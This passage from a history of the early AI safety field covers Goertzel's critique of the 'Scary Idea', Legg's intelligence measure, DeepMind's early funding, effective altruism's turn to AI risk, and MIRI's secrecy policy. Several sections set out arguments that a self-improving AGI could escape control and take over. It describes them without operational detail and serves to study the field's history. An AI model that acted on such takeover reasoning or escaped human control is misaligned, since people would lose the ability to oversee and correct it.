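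This does not fit well with Yudkowsky's account, in which he still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible in 2000 and began to fear it about two years later. Goertzel was writing 25 years after the visit, and he also dates his job at the Institute to the "early aughts", although it began in 2007.

Goertzel's job at the Institute was smaller than its title suggested. The Lifeboat biography says that he was responsible for directing the Institute's research division, but he wrote in an October 2010 essay, which IEET republished, that he had never directed any research there except OpenCog. Someone at the Institute later wrote on LessWrong that Goertzel had never received a salary and had long opposed the Institute's ideas. If so, he should not count as one of its paid staff in 2008, and the two institutes' paid work on AI risk was probably closer to 1.5 full-time equivalents than 3.

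Critics complained that the Institute wrote no code and that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it funded a software project and appointed a director with a PhD, hoping to become more credible. According to another comment from inside the Institute, neither step changed anyone's mind, and only famous names such as Thiel and Kurzweil had ever helped.

Goertzel benefited more from the arrangement. The Institute and his company Novamente provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008, which he called instrumental in getting the project started. He also got to speak at the Singularity Summits. When the Institute, under Vassar, dropped OpenCog, Goertzel had no research left to direct, so he gave up the title in 2010 and stayed on as an adviser.

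### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" soon after posting about his AGI work. Many readers who shared the Institute's views had responded to that post by saying they hoped he would fail, so that he would not kill everyone. One compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection to the Institute, but several others had made similar comments.

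He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. The Scary Idea was the much stronger claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it harmless is highly likely to cause human extinction. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for this, so he assembled one himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
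- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so quickly that nobody can stop it.
- If the AGI that does this is not provably friendly, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible but wasn't convinced of it. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed over the centuries and already took many forms. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a very intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view of how probable the last premise was and thought people would learn this by experimenting with early AGIs.

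He mainly objected that the Institute's supporters treated a possible outcome as a likely one. To use invented numbers, if the first premise has an 80% chance of being true and each of the others has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 10%, which is far from near-certain doom. But a 10% chance of extinction would still justify a great deal of safety research, and a disaster could also happen in other ways. Goertzel showed that the strong claim lacked a good argument, but the weaker case for worrying about AI remained mostly intact.

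Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise. It also needs a precise mathematical definition of "safe", and human values are too vague and changeable to base one on. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might come close to being provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

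He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants or robot butlers, and study how they behaved. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought delay would also harm people, because an AGI could help cure diseases that kill people every day.

Developers today build systems and then test them, which is closer to Goertzel's proposal than to the Institute's approach. But Goertzel did not explain how humanity would make its collective decision. He also wrote in the same essay that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, which makes the option to pause hard to believe.

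His 2025 article makes a better objection to the first premise. He argues that people will build AGIs that start with some version of human values and serve at least some humans, rather than pick a mind at random. This is true, and it makes the argument from random minds weak. But it does not rule out the failure in Yudkowsky's story about the tanks, where the researchers chose their data on purpose and the network still learned the wrong thing.

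In 2010, Goertzel named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil as well-informed people who rejected the Scary Idea. By 2025 he was calling Bostrom's *Superintelligence* an "influential anti-AGI work" and saying that all its ideas had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing.

The two sides remained on good terms. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, from January 2012, opens with a list of things the two men agreed on, including that technology could prevent involuntary death. Goertzel now argues for open AGI development that no small group of companies or governments controls (Shapira, *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*).

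### Shane Legg's thesis

Legg was closer than Goertzel to the Institute's view of the danger, and his company was more successful. He defended his doctoral thesis in Lugano, Switzerland, on 17 June 2008, according to USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The thesis was about AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect learning agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes, giving more weight to shorter programs, and then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but researchers can use it as an ideal to approximate.

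Legg and Hutter also used this approach to define intelligence. Their measure adds up how well an agent does in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

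An agent scores well on this measure if it is good at getting rewards of any kind, whether or not they are good for people. High intelligence therefore does not imply good goals, which was also Yudkowsky's view. *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008) ends by discussing what superintelligent machines would mean for the world.

The Singularity Institute awarded him a $10,000 prize when he finished, according to his biography in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). The biography calls it the "$10,000 Canadian" prize, which could refer to the currency or to a Canadian branch. The prize was small, but it was more than a quarter of what Salamon earned in a year.

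Legg then took a research post at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for computational neuroscience at University College London, and continued to speak to people interested in superintelligence. On 31 October 2009 he gave a free talk to London transhumanists on the theory of intelligent machines. *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009) lists the talk's topics, the last of which was "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" In March 2010 Legg spoke at the Oxford Martin School, FHI's parent institution, on what AGI designers could learn from the brain.

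### How DeepMind found its money

Legg met Demis Hassabis at the Gatsby Unit. Hassabis was a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy who had also designed computer games. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to build AGI. Few investors would have taken that goal seriously then, but Thiel was already giving money to the Singularity Institute, which held its Summit that August in San Francisco, where he had a house.

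The New York Times reported in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel at that house. Hassabis had planned what to say. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which also draws on The New York Times, says he told Thiel that the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value.

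Thiel invested £1.4 million (about $2.2 million at the time) of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the company's relations with its later owner. This was roughly nine times what he gave the Singularity Institute in a year. The difference shows how much more money a company building AGI could attract than a charity concerned with its risks, even from the same person. It doesn't measure how much he cared about each, because one was an investment and the other a gift.

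Thiel remained a donor to the Institute although he did not share its main fear. At the 2009 Summit he said the economy needed new technology, so he worried more about the singularity taking too long than about robots rising up. He then used a contact he had made through the Institute to help start an AGI company.

*Book review* summarises Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind based on extensive access to Hassabis. According to the review, Thiel liked the company in 2010 partly because almost nobody else believed in AGI. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because he thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre. Hassabis disliked raising money, and in January 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google for $600 million, though he was unenthusiastic about joining it. Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000%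 return.

At that rate, Thiel's £1.4 million became about £71 million, enough to fund the Singularity Institute at its 2010 level of spending for well over a century.

Hassabis also spoke at FHI's January 2011 conference on AI, when DeepMind was, in Sandberg's words, "newly founded". The conference gave him an audience that did not find AGI ridiculous, and FHI's researchers met someone who was trying to build it. This was useful to Bostrom, who was writing about AGI with very little evidence of how anyone would build it.

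Legg still talked openly about the danger. In a written interview on LessWrong in June 2011, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. DeepMind had no products to advertise at the time, so he probably meant it. But he thought the right response was to build AGI carefully, while the Institute wanted to develop the theory of friendliness first.

### Jaan Tallinn

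Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays online in 2009 and arranged to meet him in California. He looked for a rebuttal to the essays and began to give money after he failed to find one.

For a month from 21 December 2010, Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched every dollar other people gave to the Institute, up to $125,000. Timelines calls this the Tallinn–Evans Singularity Challenge. If other donors gave the full amount, the campaign brought in $250,000, as much as Thiel gave in a year. Thiel had run a similar challenge in the winter of 2005–06, when other donors gave the full $100,000 he had offered to match.

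Matching encourages people to give because each dollar appears to count twice, but it does so only if the large donors would otherwise have kept their money. Tallinn already supported the Institute and might have given without the challenge. But the challenge also showed publicly that a successful engineer took the Institute seriously. The Institute had hoped to get the same recognition from Goertzel.

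Tallinn also invested in DeepMind through his investment fund, which joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. That share was worth about $6 million at the price Google paid, more than nine times what the Institute spent in 2010. Tallinn has pointed out that the common claim that he and Thiel funded DeepMind's beginnings is misleading, because he took no part in the first round.

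Tallinn's small stake gave him little power over DeepMind's decisions, but investors can talk to founders and learn about their plans, which outsiders usually cannot. His money also helped the company build the technology he feared, and gave him a financial interest in its success. He accepted the same trade-off in 2021, when he led the first investment round of Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

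### Toby Ord and effective altruism

The alliance with effective altruism began in Oxford. In November 2009 Ord, who worked unpaid with FHI, and fellow philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good, which at first meant charities for people in poor countries.

In his history of FHI, Sandberg identifies Ord's paper "The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health" as an important early text. Ord showed that some health programmes did far more good per dollar than others. If one programme saves 100 years of healthy life and another saves one year for the same money, a donor who picks the second loses 99% of the good they could have done. Ord's argument implies that choosing a cause is at least as important as being generous.

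The same reasoning led some effective altruists to AI. If research on a problem has diminishing returns, extra money does more where people have spent little. For example, if each doubling of a field's spending bought the same amount of progress, an additional $100,000 would buy about 90 times as much progress in a field that had spent $400,000 as in one that had spent $40 million. Spending on AI risk was around the lower figure in 2009, and the possible loss included everyone alive and all future generations.

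Using this calculation to pick a charity has two problems. It assumes that both fields can use the money equally well, but the Singularity Institute said in 2011 that it had no immediate plans for additional money. A field may also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, in which case even the first doubling would achieve nothing. Neglect is a reason to look closely at a cause, and Karnofsky was unimpressed when he looked closely at this one.

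According to Sandberg, effective altruists and FHI influenced each other. Effective altruists took on FHI's interest in existential risk and humanity's place in the universe. FHI began to choose research topics by asking where its work would make the most difference compared with what would happen anyway. This discipline was useful because FHI's interests had been so broad.

By 2013 concern about extinction risk was spreading among effective altruists. Katja Grace attended a weekend held by the Centre for Effective Altruism in Britain, where three advocates argued for working on global poverty, animal welfare and extinction risk. More people moved towards extinction risk than away from it. The attendees had come for a weekend to debate how to do good, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public, but they were the people AI risk researchers most needed as donors and colleagues.

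The alliance made effective altruism harder to explain, because a donor could check whether a charity had delivered mosquito nets but not whether a paper on decision theory had made extinction less likely. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the present harms of automated systems, criticises the movement for a narrow idea of reason based on calculation. It describes longtermism, a related view, as holding that effects on the far future, such as the chance of extinction, should dominate present concerns, such as building a hospital. Many effective altruists still give mainly to global health, so this does not describe everyone in the movement, but there is a real conflict over what to fund.

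Scandals in the effective altruism movement also hurt AI safety. When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, the field lost one of its largest donors, and critics had an obvious example of where effective altruist reasoning could lead.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky and Tallinn corresponded from 10 May to 24 June 2011, and Karnofsky posted the exchange to GiveWell's mailing list on 18 July. The immediate result was that Karnofsky publicly refused to recommend the Institute in 2012. Karnofsky, Tallinn and Amodei had all been on the first call. Karnofsky went on to direct much of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic, with Tallinn as one of its first investors.

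Karnofsky announced in 2016 that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk and about the promise of the effective altruism community. By then he ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and whose money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Neural networks were now succeeding at many tasks, and well-known AI researchers were discussing the risk in public, so he could consult the experts whose silence had bothered him in 2011.

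Open Philanthropy gave the former Singularity Institute $500,000 in 2016, despite serious reservations about its research, and another $3.75 million in 2017. Also in 2017, it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory trying to build AGI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. That commitment was about seven times the total of the two grants to the institute, which had raised the alarm about AI.

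The grant gave Open Philanthropy a voice in OpenAI's decisions, which the Institute had never had in any company. It also made it difficult for Open Philanthropy to remain independent of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei, by then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother. The people judging the laboratory's risks were therefore close to people who worked there, although people in a small field are bound to know each other and disclosure was the right response.

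### Did AI companies invent the fear?

Some people believe that AI companies invented the danger of extinction to make their products sound powerful. The dates rule this out.

| Year | Warnings about AI | AGI developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge names human extinction as a possible result | |
| 2004 | Yudkowsky describes an AI that destroys humanity by accident | |
| 2005 | FHI opens | |
| 2008 | Omohundro's paper, Yudkowsky's chapter and FHI's survey | OpenCog starts; Legg finishes his thesis |
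| 2010 | | DeepMind is founded |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | | OpenAI is founded |
| 2021 | | Anthropic is founded |

The warnings came years before any of these companies had a product to sell. They were also poor publicity in 2008, when the AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public rather than make AI sound more powerful, and the Singularity Institute struggled to get attention. The institute did have a financial motive, since it asked for donations to prevent the disaster it described. But a programmer as able as Yudkowsky could have earned more in industry, so he probably wasn't doing it to get rich.

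The dates do not show that companies are sincere today. A company can adopt an old, honest fear because it is useful. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and strict rules can hurt small competitors more than large ones. Goertzel warns of this second effect in a 2025 article, where he argues that talk of doom may lead to regulation that hands control of AGI to a small elite.

AlgorithmWatch objects instead that leading proponents of AI present superintelligence as inevitable, and quotes as an example a claim to know how to build AGI. That criticism applies well to companies but less well to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who thought people could still affect how AGI turned out and asked them to try. Knowing where the fear began helps little in judging a particular company's statement. It is more useful to ask whether the company accepts sacrifices, such as delaying a product,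 that its stated fear would justify.

### Did the worriers help to start the race?

The claim that people who feared AGI helped start the race to build it is hard to dismiss. The Institute's first official purpose was to create a self-improving AI, and it later gave money to OpenCog and a prize to Legg. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through its Summit, and Tallinn invested in DeepMind and then Anthropic. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, citing his role in DeepMind's funding and in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic of his company, but the part about DeepMind agrees with the other evidence.

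These contributions had very unequal effects. OpenCog received the most direct help but mattered least, because the leading systems of the 2020s came from neural networks rather than Goertzel's designs. Legg received the $10,000 prize after finishing his thesis, so it cannot have caused him to write it. The introduction to Thiel cost the Institute nothing and probably had the largest effect, since he provided 70% of DeepMind's initial funding when few others would have invested.

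OpenAI's founders, including Elon Musk, started a competitor to DeepMind in 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. Musk and Sam Altman had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It was predictable that warnings about AGI would encourage a race to build it. Someone who believes that AGI is coming and that its first owner will shape the future has a reason to stop careless people from building it, but may find it easier to start a more careful company, which gives the other companies a reason to hurry.

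Other causes would have produced much of the race anyway. A team at the University of Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, with no help from the Institute or FHI. Google had already started a deep-learning project in 2011. Computers were becoming cheaper, and any large technology company could see that better AI would be profitable. The worriers therefore probably brought the race forward and influenced who led it, but are unlikely to have caused it.

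Some people defend the companies by arguing that an earlier start was safer, because if large language models had come later, computers would have been faster and progress more sudden once it began. The leading companies might also have cared less about extinction. Critics reply that safety-minded researchers sped up the competition by releasing impressive models, with no direct safety benefit. The first argument depends on how much people would have used a delay to prepare, which neither side can measure.

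The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that the community had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". Someone who shared his post on the Effective Altruism Forum no longer really considered himself an effective altruist, because he thought most of effective altruism's money, power and influence supported this camp.

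Hassabis, who got his start among people who feared such a race, said in June 2026 that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He feared a race to the bottom between the leading laboratories and called for regulation quick enough to keep up with them.

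## Which habits of the later field began here

Four habits of today's AI safety researchers date from around 2008. The early researchers kept some results private, argued in blog posts with explicit probabilities, chose their work by asking where one more person would help most, and relied on friends and a few rich donors. The community's small size could explain all four, since a few isolated people have hardly anyone to fund them or review their papers.

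If the field's small size explains the habit, the habit should have faded as the field grew from about three full-time equivalents to about 1,100. It should also have appeared at both FHI and the Singularity Institute, which were about equally small.

### Keeping results private

The Institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that publishing knowledge useful for building an AGI could "work directly against our mission". But they were also trying to publish in academic journals, so they had to separate the ideas they could safely publish from those that might help someone build an AGI.

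In November 2018, Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that research at the Institute, by then called MIRI, would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results internal unless they explicitly decided to release one, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, worried that nobody could tell in advance whether an insight about safety would also make AI more powerful. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This keeps errors under control but does not make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, Soares thought, MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering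 the machine-learning methods that can. A theory of safe AI might be just as useful to people who did not care about safety.

Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not worked out, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time. Soares compared these ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations.

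Soares wrote that ordinary AI researchers had no use for MIRI's theories, but he also feared that the theories might help them. These reasons fit together a little awkwardly, though both can be true if an idea takes ten years to become useful. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how companies built it.

Small size is a poor explanation for this policy. Soares expected it to make recruiting, fundraising and getting outside criticism harder, and he wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted it years earlier. By 2018 MIRI had more money, and other groups were doing much of the outreach. The worry behind the policy dates from when the Institute was small and poor, but acting on it fully took more money and a larger field.

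MIRI's fundraiser that winter, which gives a rough check on one of these drawbacks, raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018). That was nearly twice its first target but short of its second, $1.2 million. Many people were willing to fund research they might never read, though nobody knows how much a more open MIRI would have raised.

The Institute's theory of AI explains the worry better. If the first team to build an AGI might decide the future, any help to a less careful team is dangerous. Salamon, quoted by Soares, says MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, was not dangerous before releasing it. She says it did something similar with timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky published in 2010. FHI was just as small but published about two journal papers a month in its early years. The comparison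 is imperfect because much of FHI's work was on topics, such as the ethics of enhancement, that could hardly have helped anyone build an AGI.

Some people in the field, including Ajeya Cotra, think that groups such as MIRI were too secretive. Cotra was one of 17 AI safety experts whom McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). McLean suspects that secret results are poor because few people have criticised them, and because a group with impressive results would be tempted to share them. The first reason is good, and Soares had listed the loss of feedback among the drawbacks of secrecy. The second is weaker, because a group that really fears its results will keep them secret however impressive they are.

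AI companies now hold back research too, mostly for other reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that, from around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. These companies would probably have become secretive even without the Institute, but the fear of helping a careless rival gives them a respectable reason for restrictions their lawyers already want.

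### Blog posts and probabilities

Yudkowsky had no degree and worked on an unusual subject, so journals would have been a slow and uncertain way to reach the few people who cared about it. On a blog he could publish an argument and get objections the same day. The Extropians had already been arguing on an email list since 1991, nine years before the Institute existed, and many of the people who later wrote or read the blogs had learned to debate there.

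FHI helped to start the blog Overcoming Bias, but its staff also published heavily in journals. Sandberg recalls that they felt strongly constrained to write papers other academics could recognise as academic work. FHI and the Singularity Institute had similar incomes and concerns, but only FHI had a university judging its output, which explains their different publishing habits better than their size does.

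People at both institutes often gave explicit probabilities. In 2008 FHI asked conference guests for the chance of human extinction, and in 2009 LessWrong asked its readers for the chance of a global catastrophe. There was no AGI to measure, so these numbers were guesses that could be mistaken for measurements. But they let people see how much they disagreed. If Tallinn put the danger above 10% and someone else put it at one in a million, they knew they had a large disagreement to discuss.

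Researchers still ask each other for these numbers, though some doubt their value. Daniel Filan told McLean that human-level AI could arrive within ten years and that it would be weird if it were more than a hundred years away. He said he could try to be more precise, but "you're not gonna get tons more info from the numbers". McLean also charted how many more breakthroughs the interviewees expected before human-level AI, counting only those as important as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. McLean admitted guessing some of the answers from the "vibe of the conversation".

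Asking more people has not settled such questions. McLean compares three larger forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The median was 2047 in an AI Impacts survey with 1,714 respondents, 2031 among 154 forecasters on the website Metaculus, and 2032 among 313 people on Manifold, a prediction market. The questions differed somewhat, which may explain part of the 16-year gap, but someone who saw only one figure could easily think they knew much more than they did.

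Many alignment researchers still publish on LessWrong, sometimes before or instead of writing a paper. A more selective site, the AI Alignment Forum, grew out of it. According to Transformer, new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in AI alignment is not enough. Newcomers to the Singularity Institute had to prove themselves in much the same way.

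David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has asked researchers outside universities why they avoid the usual conferences and journals. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, or were too busy. Krueger thinks that some of the community's confident claims, such as that AIs will be rational agents, lead established academics to dismiss the community as ignorant.

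Today's researchers also have a reason to publish quickly that the Institute did not have in 2008. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years anywhere else. Machine-learning researchers in general now post papers online before review, and they have good reason to be frustrated with peer review, since some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Because publishing quickly is normal across AI, the habit cannot be a relic of a few isolated blogs.

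Ignoring reviewers entirely is less common and has drawbacks. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods. A competent reviewer would catch many of these cases, which readers who know only LessWrong might miss.

### Working where it makes the most difference

FHI could not study every threat to humanity, so its staff discussed from early on how to choose between them. Sandberg writes that they left many worthy topics to other people or to the future and tried to work where their "marginal benefit was greatest". Marginal benefit here means the difference one more researcher makes, which is usually larger on a neglected problem.

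Sandberg wrote this in 2024, so he may have described the early discussions in later vocabulary. In April 2006 Bostrom wrote only that FHI would focus on questions where new insights would bring the greatest payoff. FHI's public mission statements were broad for years. In October 2008, for example, its stated aim was "to bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity". FHI did not say on its website until 2016 that it chose questions that were critically important and unduly neglected, and that it had some idea how to answer. By then it had worked alongside effective altruists for years.

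A small institute with little money had an obvious reason to think this way, because it had to choose its work carefully. But the lack of money also made the principle hard to follow, since FHI had to write reports on enhancement for the European Union. Sandberg compares FHI's outlook to that of Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who asked scientists what the important problems in their fields were and why they were not working on them. Bell Labs was large, famous and well funded, so researchers do not need to be few or isolated to ask these questions.

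MIRI used similar reasoning in 2018. Soares thought most activity motivated by fear of AGI was by then going into outreach, influence and building the field, so MIRI would help more by working directly on the technical problem. In the early 2000s the same reasoning would have supported outreach, since hardly anyone had heard of the problem.

People in the field still argue this way about their research. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt told McLean that more effort should go into testing how models behave, relative to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts inside a neural network do. Cotra thought behavioural tests could provide up to 85% of what people needed. Interpretability might in principle provide everything, but she thought researchers had made no real progress towards that and might not have time. A few interviewees thought their colleagues already spent too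 long on such comparisons.

Three interviewees said the field had long underestimated what it could achieve through government and public opinion. Holly Elmore suspected that researchers had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was "the work that I also happen to find fun and interesting". Her suspicion is plausible for the Singularity Institute, whose staff enjoyed mathematics and mostly distrusted politics. But the institute had three or four employees and no political contacts, so research may have been the most useful thing it could do.

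The habit can also crowd a neglected topic, because many people who take advice from the same few organisations may all move to it. Mechanistic interpretability has attracted so many trainees that some established researchers have taken it up to meet the demand for supervisors. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers close to them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject.

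### Friends, houses and a few donors

In 2009 fifteen members of LessWrong moved into one house to work for the Singularity Institute. In 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that they were thinking about upgrading their "living/working facilities". Shared housing was cheap and let newcomers show within a few weeks how well they could think. The Institute needed its own way to judge people because no university offered a degree in Friendly AI. It also treated the achievements of its own circle as evidence of success. The staff told Karnofsky that a friend of the community had got a job on Google's AGI team, and offered this as a small sign that outsiders valued them.

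FHI also depended heavily on finding the right people, although it had formal job interviews. It hired people on contracts of two or three years, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and later offered extensions to about 30% of them. One former member told Sandberg that nobody could replicate FHI by copying its structure, because its success depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

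Oxford preferred people with conventional careers at elite universities, and Sandberg writes that this practically blocked FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. But he also thinks FHI's informal approach had limits, because the institute needed more internal structure as it grew and partly failed to create it.

The field still relies on a few donors, as it did in its early years, but the sums are much larger. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to AI safety groups and researchers since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Many training programmes for new researchers depend on a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a review for donors, had already warned that the field should not depend on a single person, "even if that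 person is awesome".

MIRI's 345 donors gave an average of about $2,700 each, which shows that smaller gifts can still matter. But their total was only about a quarter of the $3.75 million that Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI in 2017.

The personal ties have grown with the money. Transformer says few AI safety researchers in the Bay Area lack close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and went on to head safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The evaluation group METR began as a project of his research centre, and several of its staff came from AI companies.

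These ties also save time. Alex Altair, who recently chose people for a small research team, said that he has to vet a stranger, whereas someone he already knows is "just so much easier". University scientists often marry each other too, but people in AI safety may have to criticise a company where their partner or closest friends work. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith, though this is hard for outsiders to check.

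### Two studies of the community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), scholars outside the field, connect these habits in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. To show how this community maintains itself, they examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

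Their main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums after work. The same community has influenced the student's moral views and career and supplies the research the student reads. Its members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas reach people who have never heard of LessWrong.

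Shazeda Ahmed started the project in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used this money to take a term off teaching and treated it as an ordinary grant, without asking about the ideas behind it. She also met people wearing effective altruist clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. In the early years, too, people came to a house in California partly for companionship.

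This research explains how the habits survive better than where they came from. Career advice and prize competitions became important only when there was money to pay for them. Ahmed and her co-authors also described one community in depth rather than comparing it with others. Economists, climate scientists and AI ethicists also recruit students, share values and read each other's work, so without a comparison it is hard to know how unusual AI safety is.

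In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that so many companies want to build AGI because of a "TESCREAL bundle" of ideologies. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a coming singularity), cosmism (a hope of spreading through space and transforming humanity), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the framework behind much of the drive towards AGI has Anglo-American roots. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper traces these roots through transhumanism to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

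Gebru and Torres draw their evidence from writings by leading figures in the AGI movement, journalists' reports on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that profit explains at most half of what AI companies do. DeepMind's founders knew these ideas before they started the company, and Torres thinks that without the ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

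The history supports part of this. The Extropian mailing list brought together Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson and Yudkowsky, and DeepMind found its first large investor through the Singularity Institute. But the worry about machines is older than the Extropian movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, they came closer to dominating people. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

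The idea of a bundle also hides serious disagreements. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog but disagreed about how AI would develop, and Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone should build an AGI before proving it safe. McLean found that AI safety experts opposed the standard views more often than expected and seemed more divided than outsiders might think. Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. These disagreements are good evidence against treating the whole community as having one opinion, but weaker evidence against the claim that its members share a history, a set of questions and a source of money.

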